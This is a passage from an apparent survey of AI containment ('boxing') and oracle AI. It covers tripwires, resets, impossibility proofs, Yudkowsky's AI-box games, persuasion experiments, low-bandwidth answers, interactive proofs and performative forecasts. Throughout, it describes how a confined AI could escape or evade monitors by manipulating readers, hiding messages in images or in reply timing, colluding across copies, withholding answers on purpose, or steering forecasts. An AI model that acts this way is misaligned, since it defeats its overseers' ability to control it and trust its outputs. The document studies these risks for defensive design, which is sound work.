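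Staff can also withhold information that would help the system plan an attack, such as details of the researchers' lives, books on psychology or salesmanship, and manuals for the machine it runs on. Security engineers normally distrust protection that relies on secrecy, but Babcock and his co-authors thought it was more reasonable here because the researchers control everything the system learns from. They have much less control over a language model that has already been trained on a large part of the internet. Its operators can still withhold the readers' names, the record of earlier sessions and the design of the alarms. But they have to assume that the model can't infer these things from the questions, and nobody has a good theory of how much a very capable system could infer from a little data. Withholding information about people also conflicts with teaching a system what people value.

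Resets put Lampson's rule about memory into practice. After each question, the operators restore the hardware and software to a known clean state. The system must never have the access needed to rewrite the firmware, the low-level code that runs before the operating system. Every random choice should come from a recorded starting number so that researchers can repeat a suspicious run exactly and inspect it. A reset clears only the machine, so a reader who pastes part of an earlier answer into a new question gives the system information from the earlier session, in wording the system chose.

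Alarms that shut the system down, which Bostrom called tripwires, can check for technical signs, such as code running where it shouldn't, or for signs in the system's reasoning, such as a plan to deceive its developers. The second kind requires people to understand how the system represents its plans. Both kinds depend on the system being unable to study the alarms and work around them, and on the staff believing them. After several false alarms, someone may well switch a tripwire off.

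The rules for staff have to cover ordinary dangers as well as strange ones. An employee might release the system for ideological reasons, and a working prototype will attract spies. The system might get a message to someone who isn't supposed to read its output, perhaps hidden in an image, and ask them to do something that looks harmless, like plugging in a cable. Only a few people need direct contact with the system, so a laboratory can select and train them carefully, but those few people then face all of its attempts at manipulation.

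### A proof that no checker works for every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can correctly determine, for all programs, whether they are safe to run. This limits how far an automated check of the AI could replace human judgment. The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

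Let Harm(*P*, *x*) be a checker that takes any program *P* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running *P* on *x* would harm people. The proof shows that such a checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Pick any program *T* and input *i*. Nobody needs to know whether *T* finishes on *i*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *i* in complete isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm then does something that certainly harms people.
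3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* finishes on *i*, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the checker reports harm, *T* finishes. If it reports no harm, *T* runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for *T* and *i*, which could have been any program and any input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its available operations harms people. They define containing the machine as stopping it when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. It follows that no single procedure can contain every such machine.

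The argument is correct, but it depends heavily on the words "every" and "otherwise". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, where anyone can see what the program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers are interested in particular programs, which they can write to be easier to analyse, and they could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI uncontainable, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

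Alfonseca and his co-authors foresaw this reply and argue that engineers can verify only very restricted programs, and that a machine that restricted would be no help with epidemics or poverty. This may be true, but the theorem doesn't support claims about which machines are useful. They also softened their conclusion. In the first version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle. The published version refers to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods could in the best case make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero.

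A checker can also avoid the theorem by blocking every program that it can't prove safe within, say, an hour. It will block many harmless programs, so it doesn't meet the paper's definition of containment, but if its proofs are sound it will never approve a harmful one. Limiting how long a program can run helps for a similar reason. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, but you can find out whether a program finishes within a billion steps by running it for that long.

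The paper's own example shows that an impossibility of this kind doesn't rule out solving particular cases. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before stopping, and no general method can identify all of them. In 2021, the behaviour of about 40 candidates with five internal states was still unknown. In 2024, an online collaboration settled them all with a computer-checked proof.

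The most doubtful assumption for an oracle is that the machine has some operation that harms people. It's hard to think of one for a confined theorem prover whose only output is the checker's verdict of "valid" or "invalid". But the AI company's oracle writes pages of advice that engineers intend to follow, and they can carry out the harmful operation for it. Verifying the oracle's code would not tell the company what those engineers will do. CSER also concedes that complex programs may have unintended consequences that are very hard to predict in practice.

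### Advice that an opponent can read

A more recent impossibility result concerns who reads an oracle's answers. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI can help people defend themselves without also helping their attackers. Their model has a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser. The defender and the attacker play a single game in which whatever one gains, the other loses. Both know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to work out the best strategy.

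The AI can't have all three of these properties at once:

- It always gives the defender enough information to compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, it leaves the attacker unable to compute his.
- It gives both of them the same advice, with everything they need to understand it.

The reason is that knowing one side's best strategy makes the other side's much easier to find. Suppose a guard can watch the left door or the right door, and a thief can try either. The guard's payoffs are as follows:

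| | Thief tries left | Thief tries right |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches left | 3 | −1 |
| Guard watches right | −2 | 2 |

The AI advises the guard to watch each door half the time, which earns her 0.5 on average whichever door the thief tries. If the thief reads this advice, he knows that both doors are worth using and only has to find the probability *q* of trying the left door that makes the guard's two choices equally good: 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = −2*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so *q* = 3/8. With two doors, he could have worked this out without the advice. With thousands of options, the published advice reduces his task to solving a set of linear equations, which is believed to be much easier to speed up with parallel computers than finding a best strategy from scratch.

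The theorem assumes that the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender and can solve such equations. It covers almost all games of this kind, except those in which ties between strategies make the equations ambiguous. It also rules out a secret key that would let only the defender read the advice. The theorem is interesting only if the attacker needs help, which depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about computation.

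The theorem neither supports nor undermines any method of isolation, because the AI in the model is on the defender's side and has nothing to escape from. But it does give a reason to restrict who reads the answers. In another of the paper's games, two players each choose one of two places to search for treasure. If the AI privately tells the defender where it is, her average share rises from a half to three quarters. If it tells both players, her share stays at a half. Mattsson and colleagues mention screening users in advance as one solution, and a confined oracle with a short list of approved readers already does this. The regulator has a similar reason to keep a list of banks likely to fail away from anyone who would bet against them. But restricting readers protects only against outsiders, and a manipulative system would try to influence the approved readers.

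### Five games and a few imitators

The best-known evidence about gatekeepers comes from Yudkowsky's role-plays as a confined AI, which he began in 2002. He and the person playing the gatekeeper talked in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't agreed to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules after those two games. The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world, and tricking him into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but he can resist however he likes, including by dropping out of character or refusing. He alone decides whether to release the AI, and he can't consult friends. If he tests something the AI has made, such as a cure for cancer, the AI player decides how the test turns out. Neither player may reveal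 anything but the result unless both agree.

Both of the first gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for much higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped, partly because he disliked how he behaved when he began to lose. Other people have tried the game with mixed results. Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He then played the two gatekeepers who offered the most money and lost to both. By his account, one of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words.

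Three wins in five games would tell us very little even if Yudkowsky had picked his opponents at random. The 95 per cent confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. But his stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he hadn't cared about the money and was curious about Yudkowsky's methods. Someone with that attitude may release an imaginary AI just to see what happens.

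Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he didn't want people to read one and decide that they would have held out. But the secrecy also means that nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would work on a real guard or to one that only makes sense in a game. They might have decided, for example, that a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously. There was also no comparison group of gatekeepers who faced a less skilled player.

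Some of the rules favour the gatekeeper. The AI player is only human and gets no credit for persuading the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint, which in reality might be as bad as a release. The games do show that a few people who felt sure they would refuse to release the AI ended up releasing it, but they don't provide a useful estimate of how often trained staff would do the same.

### Persuasion under controlled conditions

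Two recent sets of experiments have large samples, comparison groups and published methods, all of which the role-plays lack. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. In the two main groups, a partner in a live chat tried to influence each answer. The partner was either another participant, who earned money for succeeding, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

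When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent when a human argued for it. People got 70 per cent of the quiz questions right on their own, 62 per cent when a human tried to mislead them and 55 per cent when Claude did. When their partner argued for the right answer, people scored 82 per cent with Claude and 78 per cent with a human, so Claude's persuasive skill also made honest help more effective. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, but it was better at misleading people.

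Claude's lead began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by roughly one point with each question of the quiz, with most of the decline on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 61 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent before. People seem to learn to distrust a persuader after catching it being wrong, which they can do only when they know the answer.

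Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger opponents, over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. In the first two studies, the human persuaders shifted opinion by these amounts relative to the control group:

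| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which issues to use, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier chats. Even so, no human persuader in these two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

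The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6). So much of its advantage seems to come from how much it can write. In another study the AI raised over three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did, so it can influence what people do as well as what they report on a scale.

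These people were members of the public talking about politics or trivia, not trained gatekeepers, and they had little to lose if they were wrong. A gatekeeper knows that the system may be hostile, has written rules, and can walk away or ask a colleague. Moving someone about 13 points on a scale is much easier than getting them to break a rule they could lose their job for breaking. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), which suggests that expertise helps a little.

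The experiments are more relevant to a reader who has to judge whether an answer is true. An engineer evaluating a proposal for aligning a stronger AI breaks no rule by approving it. Like the quiz takers, the engineer has a confident partner and no way to look up the correct answer. The models in both sets of experiments had instructions to persuade. An oracle normally would not, but training on human approval may teach it to persuade anyway.

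Security also depends on the worst session, but the experimental results are averages. A careful reader who has only a one per cent chance of being seriously misled in each session has a 63 per cent chance of being seriously misled at least once in a hundred sessions.

### Rules for readers

The safest reader is a program. The mathematician can send each proof straight to the checker and read only the verdict. If she also reads the proof for useful ideas, she takes on more risk. Debugging logs need the same caution, since they also bring text out of the box. Babcock and colleagues recommend handling even logs and performance figures with great care once a system is intelligent enough.

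If a person has to read the answer, that person should have no power to release the system or change the box. In Yudkowsky's game, one gatekeeper had sole authority and no advisers. That suited the game, but a laboratory can divide the authority among several people and let them consult advisers. Yudkowsky suggested committees of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try.

Adding a second reader gives limited protection, because the same persuasive text can fool both. A better arrangement is for the person who approves an action never to see the oracle's answer, and to work from the first reader's own account of what to do and why. The oracle then has to persuade the approver through the first reader's words. The approver will miss some details, and a first reader who has been completely taken in may still write a convincing account.

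Dialogue lets the system see which arguments are working and adjust. Babcock and his co-authors would forbid two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence, though they don't say how to recognise that level. For weaker systems, the persuasion experiments suggest limiting replies to about fifty words and making the reader wait for them. These limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, but it was still about as persuasive as they were. Stricter limits on what an answer can contain have their own drawbacks.

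Fixing the questions in advance stops one answer from influencing what the staff ask next. The regulator can do this easily by asking for the same kind of forecast every month and writing down beforehand what it will do for each range of probabilities. It should also specify who may depart from that rule, because a persuasive answer is most dangerous when it convinces someone that this case is an exception.

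The AI company can't choose every question in advance, because research depends on following up surprises. But it could reset the system after each answer, have the reader list specific faults or gaps, and give that list to a colleague who writes the next question without seeing the answer. It should change readers periodically so that no one comes to depend on the system. Each new reader needs the record of errors that earlier readers caught. Otherwise, new readers will start out as trusting as the quiz takers were at the first question, when Claude's advantage was largest.

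## Limiting how much an answer can say

A fifty-word reply can still contain a persuasive argument. If the system has to pick its reply from a list that people wrote and approved in advance, it can't argue for anything. Some designs go further and release only the result of a program that checks whether the system has proved its answer. Both restrictions rule out many questions.

### Answers from a list

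Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call an oracle that answers from a fixed list a low-bandwidth oracle. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values escape above everything else, and could write at least one output that would get it released. Without a restriction, it will find and use that output. The builders therefore give it a list *L* of permitted answers that leaves out anything that might lead to its release. They can write the list by hand, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit everything shorter.

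If no answer in *L* leads to the oracle's release, the oracle can't get itself released by answering, however intelligent it is. This is true almost by definition, so the method's safety depends on whether a real system meets the assumptions. The box must have no other leaks, and people must judge correctly that every answer is harmless. The oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its next answer, since otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually safe but dangerous together. In a later post, *Contest* (2019), Armstrong adds that the oracle must get its reward by the end of the episode, and that nobody may ask it anything else before then. This rules out long discussions to clarify a question.

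The guarantee covers only escape, and whether the answer is true depends on the reward. Suppose the oracle must pick, from a list of eight companies, the one whose shares will do best next week. If its choice ranks *r*th, it gets a reward of (8 − *r*)/7, which is 1 for the best company, 5/7 for the third best and 0 for the worst. An oracle that maximizes this reward will try to pick the best performer. But investors who read its answer may buy the shares and push up the price, so the oracle can also earn the reward by picking a company that will do best because the oracle picked it.

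For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer to *L* to represent no output. A question is top answer preserving if the answer with the highest expected reward is the same whether or not the oracle's answer is released. The regulator's question about the bank fails this test if the forecast becomes public. With no forecast, the best answer is "5 to 20 per cent", but "over 50 per cent" becomes the best answer if publishing it sets off a run on the bank. A short list of answers doesn't prevent this, so Armstrong and O'Rourke also designed the counterfactual oracle, whose reward never depends on an answer that people read.

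Having the oracle choose from a list also works for questions whose right answer nobody could look up afterwards. A foundation deciding which of several research projects to fund can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this comparison may be entirely subjective. But the oracle then has a reason to pick whichever project will look most impressive when the foundation compares the two.

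### Counting the bits

A system can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities with *n* bits, so a choice among 8 answers carries 3 bits. The table compares this with free text, at 8 bits per character and six characters per word, including the space.

| Output | Bits |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 |
| One of 8 answers | 3 |
| 1,000 choices among 8 answers | 3,000 |
| A page of 500 words | 24,000 |

If somebody can combine the thousand answers, they can carry as much information as about 60 words of plain text. A careful sender can convey a lot in that space. The radio message that astronomers sent into space from the Arecibo telescope in 1974 had only 1,679 bits, and it included the numbers from one to ten, the chemistry of DNA and a picture of a human being. An oracle could send that much in 560 answers.

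Splitting an answer between separate oracles doesn't necessarily make it safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine builders who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but who need a 10-bit answer to choose among 1,024 possibilities. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message gets them released. The builders avoid this if they can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second.

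The timing of an answer also carries information. An oracle that may reply at any second within ten minutes has 600 moments to choose from, which adds about 9 bits to the 3 bits in its answer. To prevent this, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, put a filter between the AI and the reader. The filter accepts a message at any time in the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes.

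A bit limit restricts how much information the oracle can secretly pass out, but is much less effective at limiting harm. Suppose that if people picked one of the eight possible answers at random, then believed and acted on it, the result would be a disaster one time in a thousand. The most dangerous answer can't be riskier than all eight risks added together, so even an oracle choosing its answer to cause a disaster could raise the chance to at most 8 in 1,000. This is a real protection, but it weakens quickly as the oracle gives more answers. Four in a row allow 4,096 combinations, and the same calculation no longer rules out certain disaster.

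The protection also assumes that a random answer would have been fairly safe. But a company might ask which of two designs for a powerful AI it should switch on, when one of them would kill everyone. A random answer would have a 50 per cent chance of being fatal, and a hostile oracle would need only one bit to pick the fatal design for certain.

### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and alexei accepted that people might be able to contain the provability oracle. An imagined argument between two people, Alice and Bob, arrives at the same kind of oracle. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that the AI might end up with some other goal, and that "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to define. He adds that an oracle would have to be much safer than an AI that can act, or easier to build, to make up for being less useful.

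Alice then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with only a radio link. Bob replies that the radio waves depend on the currents in the computer's transistors, which the AI might learn to control. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, so Bob points to another weakness, the people who read its answers. When she proposes not telling it about people, he replies that it could deduce a lot from its own code. She then limits the answer to a few bits and, after another objection, fixes the time at which it comes out.

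By now Bob doubts that the answer can be worth having. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would be better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob says a hostile system could use even that choice to steer the world towards another hostile AI, perhaps one it expects to cooperate with. So Alice drops questions of that kind and proposes that people choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all their subject. The AI will send a proof to a checking program, which will output 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite will then destroy the machine.

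Bob agrees that this might work but tells Alice that it is now useless. Her example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open at the time (an AI-assisted proof came in November 2026), and Bob asks how proving it would save the world. He says that AI alignment researchers rarely have a precise theorem waiting for a proof, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He guesses that the box would have put his own field a week or a month ahead. If the AI may also suggest theorems, it again has many outputs to choose from, and it could use them to influence how people design the next AI.

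With the checker in Alice's last restriction, the AI can't produce a 1 unless the theorem has a proof. The earlier restrictions gave no such guarantee, so on the question of the two policies, the AI can give either answer and nobody can tell whether it is lying. Bob is right that one checked bit is worth little by itself for his purposes, but his standard is a single act that saves the world. People can also get far more than one bit by asking enough questions.

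### Forty questions for a forty-bit answer

Suppose an engineer wants a circuit that meets an exact specification. Any design takes 40 bits to write down, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible designs, and a program can quickly check whether a given one works. If the engineer asks for a working design, the AI can choose any of them, and it may choose one with a hidden flaw that the specification doesn't mention.

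To avoid this, the engineer first asks whether any design works. If so, the next question is whether there is a working design that begins with 0. A "yes" fixes the first bit as 0, and a "no" fixes it as 1. The engineer then asks about the second bit in the same way, and so on. With three-bit designs of which 011, 101 and 110 work, the questions go like this:

1. Does any working design begin with 0? Yes, so the first bit is 0.
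2. Does any begin with 00? No, so the second bit is 1.
3. Does any begin with 010? No, so the design is 011.

Forty such questions recover a 40-bit design. If every answer is true, the result is always the working design that comes first in numerical order, so the AI cannot influence which design is chosen.

Christiano described this method in 2010, using the example of a hostile genie that has to find a proof. He also sketched a faster version that would recover a proof a trillion symbols long in about 80 questions. It adds random constraints until only one proof is likely to satisfy them all, then releases that proof in full. Even a very long answer therefore gives the system no influence if no other answer could have been released.

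The weak point is that the AI can cause a false "no" by showing the checker nothing, whereas it has to show a working design to establish a "yes". In the three-bit example, silence at the first question leads the engineer to 101, and silence at the first two leads to 110. The AI can steer the engineer to any working design it likes in this way.

Christiano tried to prevent this with incentives. He would use a new genie for each question. If it supplied a proof, he would free it into a world where it could do no harm, and if it didn't, he would destroy it. Readers objected that the genies might all reason alike and cooperate without communicating, with some accepting destruction so that a later one could take over the world. Christiano at first replied that a genie with suitable goals would gain nothing from this. He later added a note that the scheme doesn't work.

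### Proving a "no"

A 2022 proposal does without the incentives and requires the AI to prove each "no" as well as each "yes". In the theory of computation, a type of yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Whether a theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols is a question in NP, and the proof is the certificate. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) explains that short certificates for every "no" very probably don't exist. Today's tools can certify that a logical formula has no solution, but in extreme cases the certificate fills hundreds of terabytes.

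An interactive proof replaces the certificate with a conversation between a powerful, untrusted program called the prover and a slow, honest one called the verifier. The verifier picks its questions partly at random. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but the verifier will almost certainly reject a false one, whatever the prover does.

This method covers PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The class includes all of NP, the problem of confirming that the answer to an NP question is "no", and questions such as who wins from a given position in many board games.

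A small example shows why lying is difficult. Suppose the AI falsely claims that the formula "*x* and *y*" has no solution. The verifier writes true as 1 and false as 0, which turns the formula into the product *xy*. Adding up *xy* over all four combinations of *x* and *y* gives the number of solutions, which is 1, but the AI claims it is 0.

1. The verifier asks for the total over *y* alone, as an expression in *x*. The correct expression is *x* × 0 + *x* × 1, or simply *x*. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. So the AI sends a false expression whose values add up to 0, such as 2*x* − 1.
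2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 57, and puts it in place of *x*. It does all its arithmetic on a circle of 101 numbers, with 0 following 100. The AI's expression gives 113, which is 12 on the circle.
3. The verifier works out the correct total for *x* = 57, which is 57. Since 12 and 57 differ, it rejects the claim.

The expressions *x* and 2*x* − 1 are equal only at *x* = 1, so the verifier would have missed the lie for just one of the 101 numbers it could have picked at random. The AI has to send its expression before it learns which number the verifier will pick. In a longer formula, the verifier replaces one variable after another with a random number, and each false claim forces the AI to make another. At the end, the verifier only has to evaluate the formula once.

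In the 2022 proposal, the AI and the verifier are both inside the box and only the verdict comes out. The verifier can also send the AI all forty questions in the engineer's place and release the finished design only if the AI has proved every answer. The AI can then choose only between letting out the one design that the question determines and letting out nothing, so in the table's terms it has one bit of influence over a 40-bit answer.

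The person who made the proposal didn't know how much extra work the prover would have to do. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) describes a working system in which the proof took about 2.8 times as long as solving the problem. On the largest example, a game of placing dominoes, the verifier took about one second, while a conventional checker took over 5,000 seconds. The chance of accepting a false claim was less than one in a billion, and repeating the check would reduce it further.

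Their method suits only some kinds of problem and has been difficult to extend. The 2024 system from Czerner and colleagues works with a solving procedure from the 1960s that is several orders of magnitude slower than modern ones. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, cover a much wider range of proofs, with provers that do about 150 times as much work as an ordinary solver. But their protocol needs either two provers that can't communicate or one that doesn't remember earlier questions. Since a verifier can't check either condition, they warn that such methods are unsuitable where security is needed. That warning clearly applies to using two copies of a hostile AI as the provers.

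### What a proof leaves open

The biggest limitation is that somebody has to state the question mathematically. This is possible for a circuit, and perhaps for some molecular machines, since physics and chemistry follow mathematical laws. It is much harder for "a method that makes an AI do what people intend". An interactive proof also can't simply ask a person to judge the parts that nobody can formalise, because the verifier has to evaluate the question at numbers such as 57. A person who can tell a good paragraph from a bad one can't judge a paragraph numbered 57 on a scale where bad is 0 and good is 1.

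Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found a way around this for some tasks. The AI works out every human judgement the task needs and commits to the whole set by sending a digital fingerprint of it. It then proves that its conclusion follows from those judgements. The verifier picks some of them at random and asks a person whether they are right. If the conclusion would survive errors in up to 1 per cent of the judgements, 200 spot checks catch a set with more errors than that about 87 per cent of the time, and 600 checks miss it about once in 400 attempts.

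The method fails when the conclusion depends on every judgement being right. One of Chen and colleagues' own motivating examples is a long legal contract, where a single ruinous clause may make the whole document bad. The method also requires people to know which procedure would produce the answer, even if carrying it out is impractical. Nobody can describe that procedure for alignment research, and Chen and colleagues leave such tasks as an open problem. They haven't yet tested the method on real tasks.

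An AI that can give only true answers can still choose which questions to answer. Suppose a company asks for twenty components and builds its next system from whatever it gets. The AI can supply some and pretend that the others were too hard, which gives it about a million possible patterns of answered and unanswered requests. The person who made the 2022 proposal thought this might make the whole approach unworkable. One remedy is to test different AIs on problems of various difficulty and stop using any that seem to be holding back, but this works only if people can estimate how hard each problem is. Another is to fix in advance which question will follow each possible result. This prevents the AI from influencing the plan while it is being carried out, but people then need a good plan before they have seen any answers.

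Finally, a proof can't make up for a bad question. Christiano gives the example of asking for a cure for cancer in a world where almost every cure would also wipe out humanity. Forcing the AI to give the first cure in numerical order prevents it from picking the worst one, but the first one would probably wipe out humanity too.

### Choosing the format

A sensible rule is to let the system choose only among answers that people could tolerate even if an enemy were choosing. If a program can verify the answer, people should narrow the question until only one answer can pass, and then the answer's length hardly matters. Otherwise, they should write a short list of possible answers, all of which they could tolerate, release the system's reply at a fixed time, and settle its reward before asking another question.

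The mathematician should receive only the checker's verdict. Publishing the proof as well would be safe from manipulation if only one possible proof were allowed, such as the shortest. But an AI that can find a proof may be unable to show that no shorter one exists, which may be far harder. If she reads whatever proof the AI sends, she should treat it as free text.

The regulator can limit each monthly answer to one of four probability ranges, which amounts to 2 bits a month and 24 bits a year. To limit the harm a wrong answer can do, the regulator keeps the forecast private, continues its ordinary supervision and uses the answer only to decide how closely to inspect the bank's books. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary inspection, while false reassurance leaves the regulator about where it would have been without an oracle.

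The AI company doesn't have a method for aligning a stronger AI, so it can't put one on a list for the oracle to choose from. It could ask its researchers to list eight possible flaws in their current plan and have the oracle pick one. They would spend a week on that flaw and a week on another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to which week was more useful. One of the winning entries in Armstrong's contest worked similarly. A hostile oracle could waste at most a week with one such answer, but the answer would provide only 3 bits of information, and the researchers would still have to think of the flaws and find the remedies. To get pages of new ideas, the company has to let the oracle choose the words, and it will need some way to judge what the oracle writes.

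## Rewarding forecasts without rewarding influence

Limiting an oracle to a short list of permitted answers doesn't stop it from choosing one that starts a bank run, if that answer would get the highest reward for accuracy. Researchers use the term performative prediction for a forecast that changes the chance of the event it predicts. Stricter standards of accuracy don't solve the problem, because a forecast that causes a disaster can be perfectly accurate.

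### How accuracy can pay for a bank run

Suppose the regulator's bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing after a published forecast of 10 per cent, and a 98 per cent chance after a published forecast of 98 per cent. Either forecast would be correct if published.

Forecasts are often scored by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. The lower forecast has an expected error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The higher forecast, which ruins the bank, has an expected error of 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98², or about 0.02, which is less than a quarter of that.

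Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who can't affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. To see what goes wrong, call the forecast *p* and the chance of failure once people have read it *q*. The expected squared error is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and it is zero for both forecasts. The second part is the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster can't remove. It is largest when *q* is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. A system whose forecast can move *q* can therefore improve its score by making the outcome more predictable. Switching to another proper rule doesn't help because, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out, all such rules give a higher expected score when the probabilities are more extreme.

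The best-scoring forecast usually isn't even correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it is still right after people have read it. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions about smoothness, that the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. In their own example of a bank run, the chance of failure after a forecast of *p* is

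*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9),

so the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under squared error, the best forecast is none of these but 100 per cent. It makes failure 94.6 per cent likely and has an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10 or 90 per cent.

Much weaker influence can still distort a forecast badly. Suppose that raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the risk by only one, and that 10 per cent is the only fixed point. The best-scoring forecast is then 5 per cent, although the true risk after people have read it is 9.5 per cent. The system reports about half the real danger because a low forecast reassures depositors, which makes the bank slightly safer and so slightly easier to predict. Oesterheld and his co-authors also give upper limits on such errors. When forecasts of a yes-or-no event are scored by squared error, the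 limit is half the strength of the influence, which is five percentage points here.

They also looked for better rules, and found that for events with two outcomes, a proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But the rule must then reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, perhaps with millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even the two-outcome rule gives the system a reason to prefer one fixed point to another. These results all assume that the forecaster knows how its forecast will change the outcome, so they describe a very capable system better than a weak one. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model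 that includes audits.

Another approach is to score only the first part of the error, the distance between *p* and *q*. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that scoring with an unbiased estimate of this kind of distance leads to correct forecasts. The forecasts of 10 and 98 per cent would then tie, and the system would gain nothing from a run. But nobody can observe *q*. Two independent outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ with the same chance *q* would provide an unbiased estimate, because the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) averages (*p* − *q*)², but a particular bank goes through the next ninety days only once. Even with such an estimate, a tie would still leave the system free to choose the run.

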